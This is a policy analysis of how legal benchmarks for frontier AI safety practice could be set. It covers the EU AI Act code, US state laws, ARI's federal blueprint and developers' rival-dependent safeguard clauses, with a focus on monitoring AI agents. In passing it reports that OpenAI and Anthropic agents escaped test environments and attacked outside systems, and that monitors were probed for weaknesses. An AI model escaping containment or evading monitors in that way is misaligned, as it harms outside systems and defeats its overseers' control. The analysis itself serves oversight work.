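Confidentiality makes that harder, because the Act protects A's commercial information and the office cannot simply hand A's report to B as a model. A might publish only a summary with the sensitive parts removed. The code encourages companies to share evaluation methods but does not require it, and B could truthfully say it had never heard of A's technique.

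The case also shows how progress at one company can add to another's obligations. If A publishes its method after B has reported, B may have to update its report. The code's grounds for reopening an assessment include a material improvement in evaluation methods, but only if the improvement materially undermines B's reasons for considering its model acceptable. Providers must also generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months and reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year. Both are far more frequent than the eight-year cycles in US and EU pollution law.

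### Letting outside experts define the frontier

The most developed proposal for settling such disputes is a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, and The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out that neither the Act nor the code explains which measures qualify, how to decide between competing claims, or when new evidence should change what regulators expect. One of the 17 authors, Marta Ziosi, was a vice-chair of a working group that drafted the code.

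The memo's central claim is that what providers do cannot alone determine the state of the art. The Future Society (2026), in its summary of the memo, bases this claim on the glossary, where best practice depends on acceptance by providers. A standard that goes beyond best practice therefore needs some other validation. The memo proposes that this validation come from scholars, civil society and independent experts, as well as providers. Anyone may advance the frontier if the evidence is robust, for example because other researchers have reviewed or reproduced the result.

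This seems the better reading because the drafters mentioned providers in one definition but not in the next, and put research and governance alongside technology. If provider acceptance determined the meaning of both terms, "beyond best practice" would mean very little.

Eder and colleagues propose three criteria for judging a measure:

- Availability means that providers can technically adopt it. Its inventor need not publish every detail, and may disclose only part of a method if full disclosure would create a security risk or make the method less effective.
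- Proportionality compares how well a measure works with the burden it imposes. If a risk is high or uncertain, the precautionary principle can justify a more demanding measure at greater cost.
- Verifiability means that people other than the providers can check the claim. This requires clear documentation and, for experiments, results that others can reproduce.

In the dispute between A and B, A's test would be available if B could also run it. It would probably be proportionate, since making 20 attempts at each of 50 simulated attacks costs little compared with training a model. It would be verifiable only if A let outsiders check the method. Otherwise, A could be far ahead of its rivals without changing the standard they must meet.

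The memo also describes a three-step process. First, monitoring would identify gaps in current risk management, for instance after researchers discover a new danger. Companies, academics and others would then develop measures to close the gaps and send their evidence to the AI Office. Finally, the office would assess whether a measure meets the criteria and announce any change in the state of the art. If necessary, the Scientific Panel, the Commission's group of independent AI experts, would help the office do this.

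Eder and colleagues want the AI Office to publish guidance on how to judge effectiveness and to open secure channels for submitting evidence. The Scientific Panel would give opinions on disputed claims, and the office would regularly consult leading researchers and government AI safety institutes. The office would also keep a register of measures that currently count as state of the art, with restricted access to sensitive details.

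The register is probably the most useful of these ideas. Before releasing its model, B could look up what the AI Office expected, instead of finding out during an investigation. The signatories already discuss the code in a taskforce that the office chairs, but The Future Society notes that a register would also inform people outside the companies.

One worry is that experts may demand methods that nobody has shown to work at scale. Suppose a university group tests a new detector on 1,000 harmless actions by an AI agent and gets one false alarm. At that rate, a developer whose agents take ten million actions a day would get about 10,000 false alarms daily. If each took five minutes to check, the developer would need more than 100 people working full-time. Automated investigators could do some of this checking, as they do at OpenAI, but the university's experiment would not have tested them.

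The memo's availability criterion only partly deals with this, because a method can be technically feasible long before it works in a large company. Adding the conditions about scale and economic viability from the EU's industrial permit law would help.

The worry is also weaker for the current code. A provider runs an evaluation on a limited number of tasks before release, so a method from a university laboratory may need little adaptation. Scale matters much more for the monitors that check an agent's daily work, but the code usually requires only that these be appropriate. A law that required state-of-the-art monitoring would need stronger evidence that a method works in practice, ideally from at least one provider that already uses it.

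Letting providers decide what counts as best practice has a different weakness. If a thorough evaluation delays each release by a month, every provider benefits from accepting a shorter evaluation as best practice. The group has perhaps five to 15 companies, so only a few would need to agree. Each can sincerely believe that its own method is good enough while having a financial reason not to examine it closely, so they could agree without conspiring.

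Outside experts also have interests at stake. The memo would give more influence to organisations like the ones that wrote it, and many specialists depend on developers for jobs, funding or access to models. But outside experts have less reason than providers to keep requirements low, and the verifiability criterion would let others check their claims. Experts seem better placed to judge which method works best, while providers' experience is better evidence of whether a company can run it.

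### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations and demand corrections (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

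These powers matter because voluntary cooperation had been uneven. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model but could not say whether it would get access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. At that time, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only government body in Europe that had been able to test Mythos directly.

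The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. But on 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the Commission's first use of these powers, so 24 August is more likely.

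More than 30 companies received requests about copyright and training data. Others received questions about safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. If a provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can itself evaluate the model under Article 92. For example, it could run A's kind of test on B's model and compare the results.

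OpenAI and Anthropic soon faced more specific questions, after agents from both companies broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems during the summer. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 9 November that the AI Office had sent the two companies further questions the previous Friday. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved.

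Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The code gives a provider five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved, so the five days may never begin for a company that monitors little.

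*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked the companies how they had changed their safety practices in response to the incidents, and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These questions bear more directly on a benchmark. Because both companies must answer, the AI Office will be able to compare them. That comparison would not by itself show that one has fallen below the state of the art, and the requests do not show that the office has adopted a method for deciding this.

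Some legal experts argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because it applies only to models already on the market and the agents were taking part in tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

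If that interpretation is correct, the AI Office may be unable to act on poor oversight of internal tests until it has caused damage outside the company. The code's signatories agree to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before release. But the code is voluntary, and a company could challenge any attempt to enforce that promise through the Act. A law meant to raise the standard of internal monitoring would have to explicitly cover models before release.

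The European Commission has meanwhile begun to publish more detailed guidance on the code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), dated 28 October, interprets the commitment under which a provider decides who is responsible for managing systemic risk. The report examines the commitment's wording, context and purpose, then compares it with best practices in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into recommendations and a checklist.

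That approach goes further than the code's own definition of best practice, which is based only on what AI providers do. It suits questions of management, since banks and chemical companies also need someone independent to check their risks. It would help less with technical oversight, because older industries have no equivalent of a monitor that reads a model's reasoning.

The AI Office has also used the signatories' taskforce to limit how developers compare themselves with rivals. At a meeting on 17 July, it discussed "marginal risk" clauses, which let a developer justify a risk by pointing out that rivals' models already pose it. Without limits on these clauses, one careless developer could lower the standard for the others. According to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the office said that companies may use them only in exceptional circumstances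 and under strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

Much now depends on whether the AI Office can check what companies tell it. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and that the Scientific Panel has 60 members. The Future Society and other groups argued in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that this year's most demanding obligations still rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and claims about computing power.

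Companies that have not signed the code remain subject to the Act. Meta has not signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must prove in other ways that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta has to show by its own means that it complies with Article 55. According to The Future Society, the Act as well as the code requires the state of the art, so Meta cannot avoid it altogether. But Meta has not accepted the code's definitions or the code's requirement to keep justifications. The AI Office could still use its powers under the Act to ask Meta how it evaluates its models, and could compare the answers with what signatories report. Meta might object that a voluntary code written for others cannot determine what the law requires of it.

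## US state laws, federal proposals and developers' own clauses about rivals

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law that requires large developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. None of these laws requires a developer to match another developer's safeguards. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the three laws arguably amount to a national standard in the absence of a federal one, though they focus on transparency and reporting rather than restricting how companies develop or release models.

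### Laws that hold a company to its own promises

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision and causing more than $1 billion in damage.

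The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, impose almost the same duty. All three laws list ten subjects that the framework must cover, and the first concerns best practice:

| Law | What the framework must describe | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | How the developer "approaches" incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" | Not required |
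| New York RAISE Act | "In detail", how the developer "handles" incorporating the same three things | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as in California | Every year |

The developer only has to describe what it does about best practice. Suppose one company promises in its framework that a monitor will check every action its agents take with a tool, while another promises to check one action in a hundred and explains that checking every action costs too much. Both comply as long as they do what they wrote. If the first company later checks only half, it breaks the law, although it still checks fifty times as large a share as the second.

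A company can also weaken its commitments. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification, but the company does not need anyone's approval.

California's attorney general could argue that a company cannot describe how it incorporates best practices unless it incorporates some. But the statute does not specify how many it must incorporate, or how well. The word "consensus" seems to exclude a method that only one leading company uses. Elsewhere in SB 53, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make their disclosures about new models at least as good as industry best practice. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* confirms that Illinois kept that sentence.

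SB 53 makes every large developer match the leaders in one respect, by requiring it to publish a framework. The legislature found that the major developers had already made this "an industry best practice", while some others disclosed too little. This is a best-available standard, but it covers only documents and was set once. If the leaders improve on their 2025 practice, the legislature will have to amend the law to make the others follow.

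New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The bill its legislature originally passed required reasonable safety protocols and told companies not to release models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. A court could have used leading developers' practice as evidence of what was reasonable, as courts do in negligence cases. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 but negotiated an amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original provisions with ones very close to California's.

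The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules under the act and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could probably require every large developer to report what share of its agents' actions it monitors, in a common format so that a regulator could compare the figures. But the act does not clearly allow the office to set a minimum share.

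### Audits in Illinois

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the annual audit distinguishes Illinois from the other two states. In the engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, audits begin in 2028. The developer hires an outside firm in which it has no financial interest and gives the firm unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

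The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but this phrase covers only how the audit is done. It does not require the auditor to ask whether the developer's safeguards are as good as other companies' or good enough for the danger involved.

Audits also work best when companies make precise promises. If a company promises to check every tool action, an auditor can count how many it missed, but the auditor will rarely find a clear violation if the company promises only "monitoring appropriate to the risk". Companies may therefore respond to audits by writing vaguer frameworks. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" would help prevent this, so a state that combined it with the Illinois audit would have a stronger law than either state has.

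Regular audits would help prepare for a benchmark. An outside firm would examine a developer's internal evidence every year, and a firm that worked for several developers would learn whose oversight was best. Confidentiality rules would stop it from sharing this with the other developers, but a later law could require auditors to send comparable figures to the state.

### California's laws on auditors

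On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors of AI systems. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register, and from 2029 only registered auditors may do the audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Senate Bill 813 lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risks as independent verification organizations. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote Bill 1405, said, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports.

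SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any company to "undergo a covered AI audit" as a condition of developing or operating an AI system. It also creates no liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard". If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of its standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

SB 813 uses best practice mainly for choosing auditors. When the state writes its criteria for them, it must consider best practices published by AI developers, among others, and it must revise the criteria as new practices emerge. It must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. California could therefore end up with a good, current account of how to examine an AI developer, but developers would still be free to ignore it.

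The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. This is a fair concern for companies that operate in many places, but SB 813 reduces the problem by requiring the state to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable.

On September 18, Newsom signed an executive order that brings some of the deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The order also raises the possibility of placing verification organizations inside frontier AI companies.

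### Private certification

SB 813 began as a much more ambitious bill. Under an early version, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Another version would have required private verifiers to ensure "heightened care and compliance with best practices", according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. The final law contains neither the presumption nor that duty.

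Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, argued for a similar system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise and oversee private certifiers, and developers could choose whether to seek certification. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

This has advantages for a field that changes quickly. A private body can pay salaries closer to those at AI companies and revise its standards without years of rulemaking. Because it sees how several developers work, it could also require each client to match the best method it has found, without naming the company that uses it. The legal protection gives developers a reason to join before a legislature is ready to compel them.

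The weakness is that developers choose who certifies them. Suppose one certifier requires a monitor to catch 90 of 100 simulated attacks and another requires 70. If both certificates give the same legal protection, a developer whose monitor catches 75 will choose the second certifier, and the first will lose business for being strict. The government could prevent this by setting a high minimum for all certifiers, but it would then need much of the expertise that private certification was meant to supply.

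ARI also objects to the legal protection. Under its proposed federal law, passing an examination would never protect a developer from liability, and private verifiers would lose any protection once the government relied mainly on their work. ARI's proposal doesn't need such incentives because its examinations would be compulsory, whereas a voluntary system has to give developers a reason to take part.

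ARI would allow private verifiers only after the government had certified that enough competent ones existed. At first, the government would examine every developer itself. In the second phase, it would share the work with a verifier the developer chose, and in the third, it would assign a second private verifier to take over most of its own examinations. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a fixed share of its revenue from any one developer.

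That last rule is hard to apply to such a small industry. If a verifier works only for five frontier developers, each supplies a fifth of its revenue on average. A strict limit would exclude verifiers that specialise in frontier AI, and a loose one would leave them dependent on a few clients.

### A federal floor that may not fall

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from August 2026, is the most detailed of the US proposals. It covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It applies to models a company uses only internally as well as those it sells, so it avoids the dispute over how far the EU Act applies to models before release.

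Each developer would publish a safety framework, as under the state laws, covering five dangers, including loss of control and AI systems that automate AI research. A federal regulator would then set minimum standards for these frameworks and revise them on a fixed cycle. In setting the standards, the regulator would draw on developers' published commitments and research, the work of government and independent scientists, and findings from examinations of the companies. Government examiners would check whether each framework meets the minimum standards and whether the developer follows it.

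ARI wants the regulator to set this minimum using independent judgment "rather than averaging industry custom or defaulting to industry best practices". If a method works at one company, that is evidence that others could use it, but the regulator may require more than any company has achieved.

The blueprint's ratchet applies from one cycle to the next. Suppose the first standards require developers to monitor every tool action and to catch 80 of 100 simulated attacks. One developer then shows it can catch 95, and the regulator raises the minimum to 90. In the third cycle, other developers argue that 85 is enough. The regulator cannot lower the minimum, even if the leader has also become less careful.

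The regulator may still change the required method. If a new monitor catches 95 attacks while examining only half of the actions, the regulator can drop the requirement to monitor every action. ARI accepts that technical requirements may loosen as safety research advances, as long as the public never has "lower safety margins than those set in the previous cycle".

But a safety margin is difficult to measure, and the blueprint does not specify whether it means the share of attacks caught or the number that succeed. Suppose a developer's agents attempt 100 serious attacks a year and its monitors catch 90, so ten succeed. If the developer runs ten times as many agents the next year, they misbehave at the same rate, and the monitors still catch 90%, then 100 attacks succeed. The public is in more danger even though the catch rate has not fallen. To hold the number of successful attacks at ten,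 the monitors would have to catch 99%.

The ratchet also depends on comparable tests. If researchers find the simulated attacks too easy and replace them with harder ones, a monitor that caught 90 of the old attacks might catch only 60 of the new ones. The regulator would need to run both tests on the same monitors to find a new minimum equivalent to the old one.

The ratchet prevents the standard from falling but does not force it to rise. Under the blueprint, a developer that demonstrates stronger measures "can prompt" the regulator to tighten the minimum, but a cautious or understaffed regulator could leave it unchanged for years. The whole law would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, although ARI writes that standards never fall.

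The proposal would at least give the regulator better data than it has now. Every quarter, developers would report how far they had automated their AI research and what share of the automated work a person had reviewed. They would also have four business days to report a major change. Most of this would stay confidential, but the blueprint would require public summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight. ARI wants figures that an examiner can check, with companies' own estimates only as a supplement.

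ARI also argues that a developer should stop further development or deployment while people disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. This would give developers a strong reason to choose safeguards that are clearly adequate. It would also give great power to whoever can start a dispute, so a statute would have to specify who can start one and how soon the regulator must decide.

### OpenAI's proposal and the federal position

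OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also published blueprints for federal legislation. Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both of California's auditing laws and, on the day Newsom signed them, urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements.

Basing duties on capabilities is sensible because a large model may be harmless, and smaller ones are becoming more capable as training methods improve. Newsom vetoed a broader AI bill in 2024 partly because it based strict standards on a model's size without adequately considering whether companies used the model in risky settings. ARI starts from a computing threshold but wants the regulator to replace it with a definition based on capabilities once a workable one exists.

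A capability test mainly determines when a company's duties begin. A law covering models that can break into protected networks still has to specify how closely developers must monitor them. OpenAI's call for mandatory rules is an advance on voluntary commitments, but such rules could set a minimum far below what OpenAI already does.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, written shortly before its blueprint, argues more broadly that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. ARI wants developers to advise the regulator because they have the deepest expertise, but not to write rules that bind them. ARI was promoting its own plan, so its criticism of the others is not neutral, but it is accurate for the three state laws, which don't require a framework to be good enough.

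The federal government was intervening in model releases without a general standard. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI called this a de facto licensing scheme and complained in August that the administration was preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". The Senate Commerce Committee was planning to consider legislation, but in September Newsom and OpenAI were still asking for national rules.

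This gave the administration more power over a release than any of the three states has, but it did little to improve ordinary practice. A developer cannot tell which of its own safeguards to improve if it does not know why the government held back a rival's model.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some developers have written the opposite of a best-available standard into their own policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to reduce the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection.

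OpenAI could use the clause only after confirming that the rival had done this and judging that reducing its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Consider two developers whose agents each attempt 100 serious attacks a year. Developer A's monitors catch 95 and developer B's catch 60. A best-available standard would require B to reach 95. Under a clause that only required A to stay ahead of B, A could drop to 61:

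| | Attacks A misses | Attacks B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| B matches A | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A falls to just above B | 39 | 40 | 79 |

If B later cut its monitoring further, A could follow again.

OpenAI's reason was that a rival's unsafe release raises the danger to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This argument is fairly convincing for misuse by customers. If one developer's model refuses to help a criminal write malicious software but a rival's equally capable model agrees, the criminal can use the rival's. The refusal then prevents little harm, while the first developer's strict filters may still inconvenience honest customers.

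This reasoning does not hold for a developer's oversight of its own agents, because an attack that A's monitors stop does not move to B. In the example, lowering A's catch rate adds 34 successful attacks, whatever B does. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should therefore have ruled out such a change, if applied honestly. A law could allow these clauses for misuse but not for internal oversight.

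Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main policy on catastrophic risks, raises a similar timing problem. Version 3.0, in effect from February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

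Developers have a serious argument against pausing alone, since one that does may lose customers, researchers and influence over regulation without making the world much safer. But suppose developer A is one month ahead of developer B, and both learn that their monitors cannot reliably control their next models. Under a policy like Anthropic's, neither would have to pause, A because its lead is too small and B because it is behind. Both would continue, although each might prefer that they both stopped. The promise to pause would therefore have no effect in a close race, when companies are most tempted to take risks.

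Both policies also require a company to judge its rivals with limited information. A developer may know what a competitor has released but very little about how the competitor monitors its agents. The developer also has a financial interest in believing that the competitor is close behind or careless. Reports to a regulator that sees every company's safeguards would be a better basis for such decisions.

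ARI claims that each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the two years before summer 2026, with no outside standard to prevent it. SB 53 would not have prevented it. If a developer's published framework has a clause allowing weaker safeguards when a rival is careless, the developer still follows its framework when it uses that clause. If the framework has no such clause, the developer can add one and publish its reasons within 30 days.

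A mandatory minimum would limit the damage without banning the clauses. If the law required every developer to catch at least 80 attacks, B would have to improve from 60, and A could fall no further than 80. Together they would then miss at most 40 attacks, slightly fewer than at the start. The companies' main reason for lowering their safeguards would also be weaker, because their rivals' safeguards could no longer be so poor.

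## Trying the methods on today's AI developers

Rules borrowed from factories and appliances would set very different minimums for the same group of AI developers. Suppose eight developers monitor 95, 90, 70, 40, 30, 10, 0 and 0% of their agents' actions. A legislature could turn these figures into a duty in at least four ways:

| Rule | Minimum share of actions | Developers that must improve |
|---|---|---|
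| Match the single best | 95% | 7 |
| Match the average of the best five | 65% | 5 |
| Match the median | 35% | 4 |
| Do what all eight accept | 0% | 0 |

US air-toxics law uses the first rule for new plants and the second, the best-five rule, for existing plants in small industries. Five developers make up 63% of this industry, so that rule does little to single out leaders. The fourth- and fifth-ranked developers monitor less than half of their agents' actions but still help set the standard. If the fifth stopped monitoring, the developer that monitors 10% would replace it in the top five, and the minimum would fall from 65% to 61%.

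With eight developers, the 12 percent rule for larger industries would cover only one, so the result would again be the single best developer's. An average of the best two (92.5%) or the best three (85%) would suit such a small group better, because only leaders would set the standard and one company's unusual result would matter less.

The last rule is a problem for any law that defines good practice by agreement, as the EU code does with "best practice". If every provider had to accept a method before it counted, the two developers that monitor nothing could block any duty to monitor.

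Coverage also reveals nothing about how many harmful actions a developer catches. A monitor can read an action and miss the danger, or staff can dismiss a correct warning. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend that outside evaluators check the whole chain: whether monitors cover the actions that matter, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether people escalate and review the warnings properly. With invented figures for each step, the order of the top three developers changes:

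| Developer | Actions monitored | Harmful actions flagged, of those monitored | Correct warnings that staff act on | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 50% | 80% | 38% |
| Second | 90% | 60% | 50% | 27% |
| Third | 70% | 90% | 90% | 57% |

The last column is the product of the other three. The third developer catches the largest share of harmful actions, but a standard based on coverage would make the first the benchmark. This calculation assumes that harmful actions are equally common in monitored and unmonitored work. If the first developer's agents misbehave only in the 5% of their work that nobody monitors, it catches none of their harmful actions.

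### Who leads depends on the measure

Several groups have compared real developers, though not to set a legal minimum. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff at the non-profit Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a 35-question survey. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

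Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+ on the US scale, where a C is worth 2.0 and an A 4.0. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each received a C, and Meta (1.32) a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The lowest score was 0.33. The single-best rule would set the benchmark at 2.66, the best-five average at 1.83 and the median at 0.88. A best-five rule would require a C-, which only the top three companies reach.

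An overall grade is a poor measure of oversight, however, because it also reflects indicators such as watermarking, privacy and military contracts. Internal monitoring is one of four indicators in the Future of Life Institute's "existential safety" domain, and the experts graded only the domain as a whole. Anthropic and OpenAI did best in it, with a D+ each. The institute attributes the top three companies' lead in this domain to their research and their support for outside researchers, so a company could lead without monitoring its own agents well.

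Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The company publishes models that anyone can download and modify, and it cannot monitor copies on other people's computers. Its objection is therefore somewhat persuasive for safeguards on customers' use, but much less so for oversight of agents that Mistral runs internally.

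Four of the nine companies (xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not answer the institute's survey, and a regulator without the power to compel answers would face the same problem. Suppose five companies report that they monitor 90, 80, 60, 40 and 20% of their agents' actions, and four report nothing. If the regulator counts the silent companies as zero, the median of all nine is 20%. If it leaves them out, the median is 60%. Under a median rule, counting silence as zero would therefore let companies loosen the standard by refusing to answer. The average of the best five is 58% either way, which is an advantage of that rule.

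Without a ratchet, a law that recomputed its minimum with each edition of the Index would have relaxed it slightly between December 2025 and July 2026. The grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell between those two editions, and only Meta's rose. With letter grades converted to numbers on the US scale, the average of the best five fell from 1.72 to 1.66. The change is small enough that the new panel member or the two new indicators could explain it.

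METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) instead compares the written safety policies of twelve companies, looking for nine elements. All twelve policies cover safeguards on released models, some form of accountability, and future updates to the policy. Nine policies set out conditions for halting a release, and eight set out conditions for halting development. Only seven state an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during tests.

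Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Counting elements is useful for finding gaps, but it cannot identify a leader when half the group ties for first. It would also do little for oversight of internal agents, because that is not one of the nine elements.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve such policies in much more detail, using 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. Much of the difference from METR's result arises because Stelling and colleagues required more specific promises. A policy could meet METR's criterion by mentioning a danger threshold, but Stelling and colleagues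 also assessed whether anyone could measure when a model had crossed it.

A legislature that used METR's method would find half the companies fully compliant. If it instead used the criteria of Stelling and colleagues and required companies to match the highest-scoring company, eleven of the twelve would fail, and the one that passed would have met about a third of the criteria.

### What outsiders have checked

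To set a benchmark for oversight, a regulator needs evidence about specific practices and should know who vouches for each piece. The table below covers three practices at the companies that lead the Index. The companies' own figures come from documents Anthropic and OpenAI published in summer 2026.

| Practice | Developer | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Anthropic | One monitor covers every output with long reasoning in the common agent programs | Reported by the company |
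| Monitoring of written reasoning | OpenAI | METR studied agents' reasoning after the Hugging Face incident | Independently checked, for one incident |
| Outside evaluators' access | Anthropic | One METR employee tested part of the monitoring for three weeks | Independently checked |
| Outside evaluators' access | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research worked on site for six days | Independently checked |
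| Outside evaluators' access | Both | Outside evaluators will have access like that of employees | Promised |
| Monitoring of agents in internal use | Anthropic | Monitors cover most internal use of agents | Reported by the company; METR tested a part in March |
| Monitoring of agents in internal use | OpenAI | Training and evaluation with tools require monitoring for the most capable models | Reported by the company |
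| Monitoring of agents in internal use | Google DeepMind | The safety framework now covers internal deployment | Promised |

The entry for written reasoning at OpenAI is weaker than its label suggests. METR studied the agents after they had done the damage, so its study does not show whether OpenAI routinely reads such reasoning in time to prevent harm.

The visits were short. In March 2026, METR's employee at Anthropic tried to defeat some of the company's monitoring systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated a single incident in July and August. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The evaluators had so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which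 were often unreliable.

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to models. Other outside testing is less independent. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay their external testers. One of its experts also wrote that Anthropic has "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". That is harsh, since Anthropic had already let METR attack its monitors, but that test was much less than an audit because it involved one person testing part of a system for three weeks.

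Outside access is probably the practice closest to being ready for a legal benchmark. Two leading companies have already provided it, so a rival could hardly call it impossible, and inspectors work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The drafter would still have to decide whether to require what leaders have done or what one of them has promised. A rule based on what they have done would require a few evaluators for a few weeks. Anthropic's chief executive has promised an ongoing arrangement, which is much closer to the continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

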